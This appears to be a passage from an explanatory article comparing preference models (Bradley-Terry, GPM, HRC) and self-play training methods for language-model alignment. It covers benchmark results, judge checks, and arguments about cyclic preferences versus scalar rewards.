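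Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers, but it may simply have learned to favour length. Results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in a two-turn conversation, support the second explanation for the longest answers. After the third round, the policy that GPO trained with the 8B GPM scored 7.54 out of 10, down from 8.03 at the start and below the 8.26 of its Bradley-Terry counterpart. GPM did better than Bradley-Terry in four of six MT-Bench comparisons with the 2B preference models, but in none with the 8B models.

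A version of GPO that adjusts each update for response length produced almost identical length-controlled rates after one round, 45.55 for GPM and 45.51 for Bradley-Terry. Both were well below the 55.66 and 53.15 that ordinary GPO reached after one round with the same judge.

### HRC's policies did better, mostly with the small preference model

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4-Turbo judged those on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The table gives win rates after three rounds. Only the AlpacaEval rates are controlled for length.

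| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13 | 33.13 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

HRC and DSPPO together beat Bradley-Terry by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard with the 2B preference model, but by only 1.3 and 1.0 with the 8B model. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a lead of one or two points could be due to chance.

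The larger HRC model also produced the weaker policy on both benchmarks, although it was much more accurate on RewardBench 2. A preference model's accuracy on separate pairs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it.

Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' results, GPM's length-controlled win rates were slightly higher than Bradley-Terry's. On Arena-Hard, Bradley-Terry beat GPM in all three rounds with the 8B preference model. On MT-Bench, GPM's policies again scored below the starting model, with 7.70 and 7.55 against its 8.07. HRC with DSPPO scored 8.24 with the 2B preference model but only 7.86 with the 8B one.

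Some of HRC's gain comes from the training schedule. With the 8B preference model and ordinary SPPO, HRC scored almost the same as Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues also compared schedules, scoring 41.90 when training started with the reward ($\lambda = 1$), 40.62 with no schedule, and 38.66 when it started with the embedding term ($\lambda = -1$). Emphasising the scalar reward therefore helped, at least over three rounds. They ran this comparison on AlpacaEval itself, so choosing $\lambda = 1$ may make the reported score slightly higher than it would be on new prompts.

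They also checked the judge. One person compared 500 pairs of answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 88% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini put the three methods they compared in the same order:

| Judge | Bradley-Terry with SPPO | GPM with SPPO | HRC with DSPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.56 | 41.14 | 41.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.25 | 35.77 | 36.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.05 | 44.89 | 46.11 |

This makes the order less likely to depend on one judge's quirks, although all three judges come from OpenAI and may share some biases.

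Huang and colleagues also reused the 2B preference models to train a different policy, Gemma-2-9B. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 38.38 to 52.20 with HRC and DSPPO, and to 48.79 with Bradley-Terry and SPPO. They did not run HRC with ordinary SPPO here, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the preference model and how much from DSPPO's schedule.

Neither paper tests whether the trained policies randomise between responses as an equilibrium policy would. The results show that training with these preference models can produce better or worse policies, but they don't show that any improvement came from handling cyclic preferences.

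### The case for keeping one reward

A scalar reward is simpler to use because the goal stays the same throughout training and there is no opponent to choose. Within a round, self-play methods also reduce each response to one number, its average result against the current batch. Unlike reward maximisation, they recalculate that number as the policy changes.

A reward is also convenient when a developer generates many responses and shows the user only the best, because the developer can pick the one with the highest score. With a cyclic preference model, the developer could rank the responses by average win rate, but then adding a second copy of B can change the winner, as in the example above. The developer could instead find the equilibrium for the batch and draw a response at random from it, but then two users with the same question and the same batch may get different answers purely by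 chance.

A more serious objection is that randomising over a cycle may serve no one well. Suppose three equally large groups value four responses as follows:

| Group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If people always choose the response they value more, A, B and C form a cycle, and each of them beats D two thirds of the time. The equilibrium policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each and never produces D. Everyone then gets an average value of 0.64, whereas D would give everyone 0.9.

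A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same comparisons also ranks D last, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. The example therefore doesn't support using Bradley-Terry. A scalar reward learned from reliable ratings would select D.

Maximising average reward can also conflict with winning comparisons, even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, as Munos and colleagues point out. Suppose one policy always writes responses with a reward of 1, while another writes responses with a reward of 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has twice the average reward but wins 42% of comparisons with the first. Which policy is better depends on whether the rewards measure how much people benefit.

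In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use the equilibrium to find which AI agents suit a given prompt or group of users. They count every agent with a positive probability as a winner, rather than drawing one at random. They add a penalty that makes the equilibrium unique and keeps small errors in the estimated preferences from changing it abruptly. The penalty can also include each agent's cost, which favours cheaper agents. A set of winners helps a developer who has to choose a single response only if it excludes some of the options. Without a penalty, the set contains all three responses in this section's cycle.
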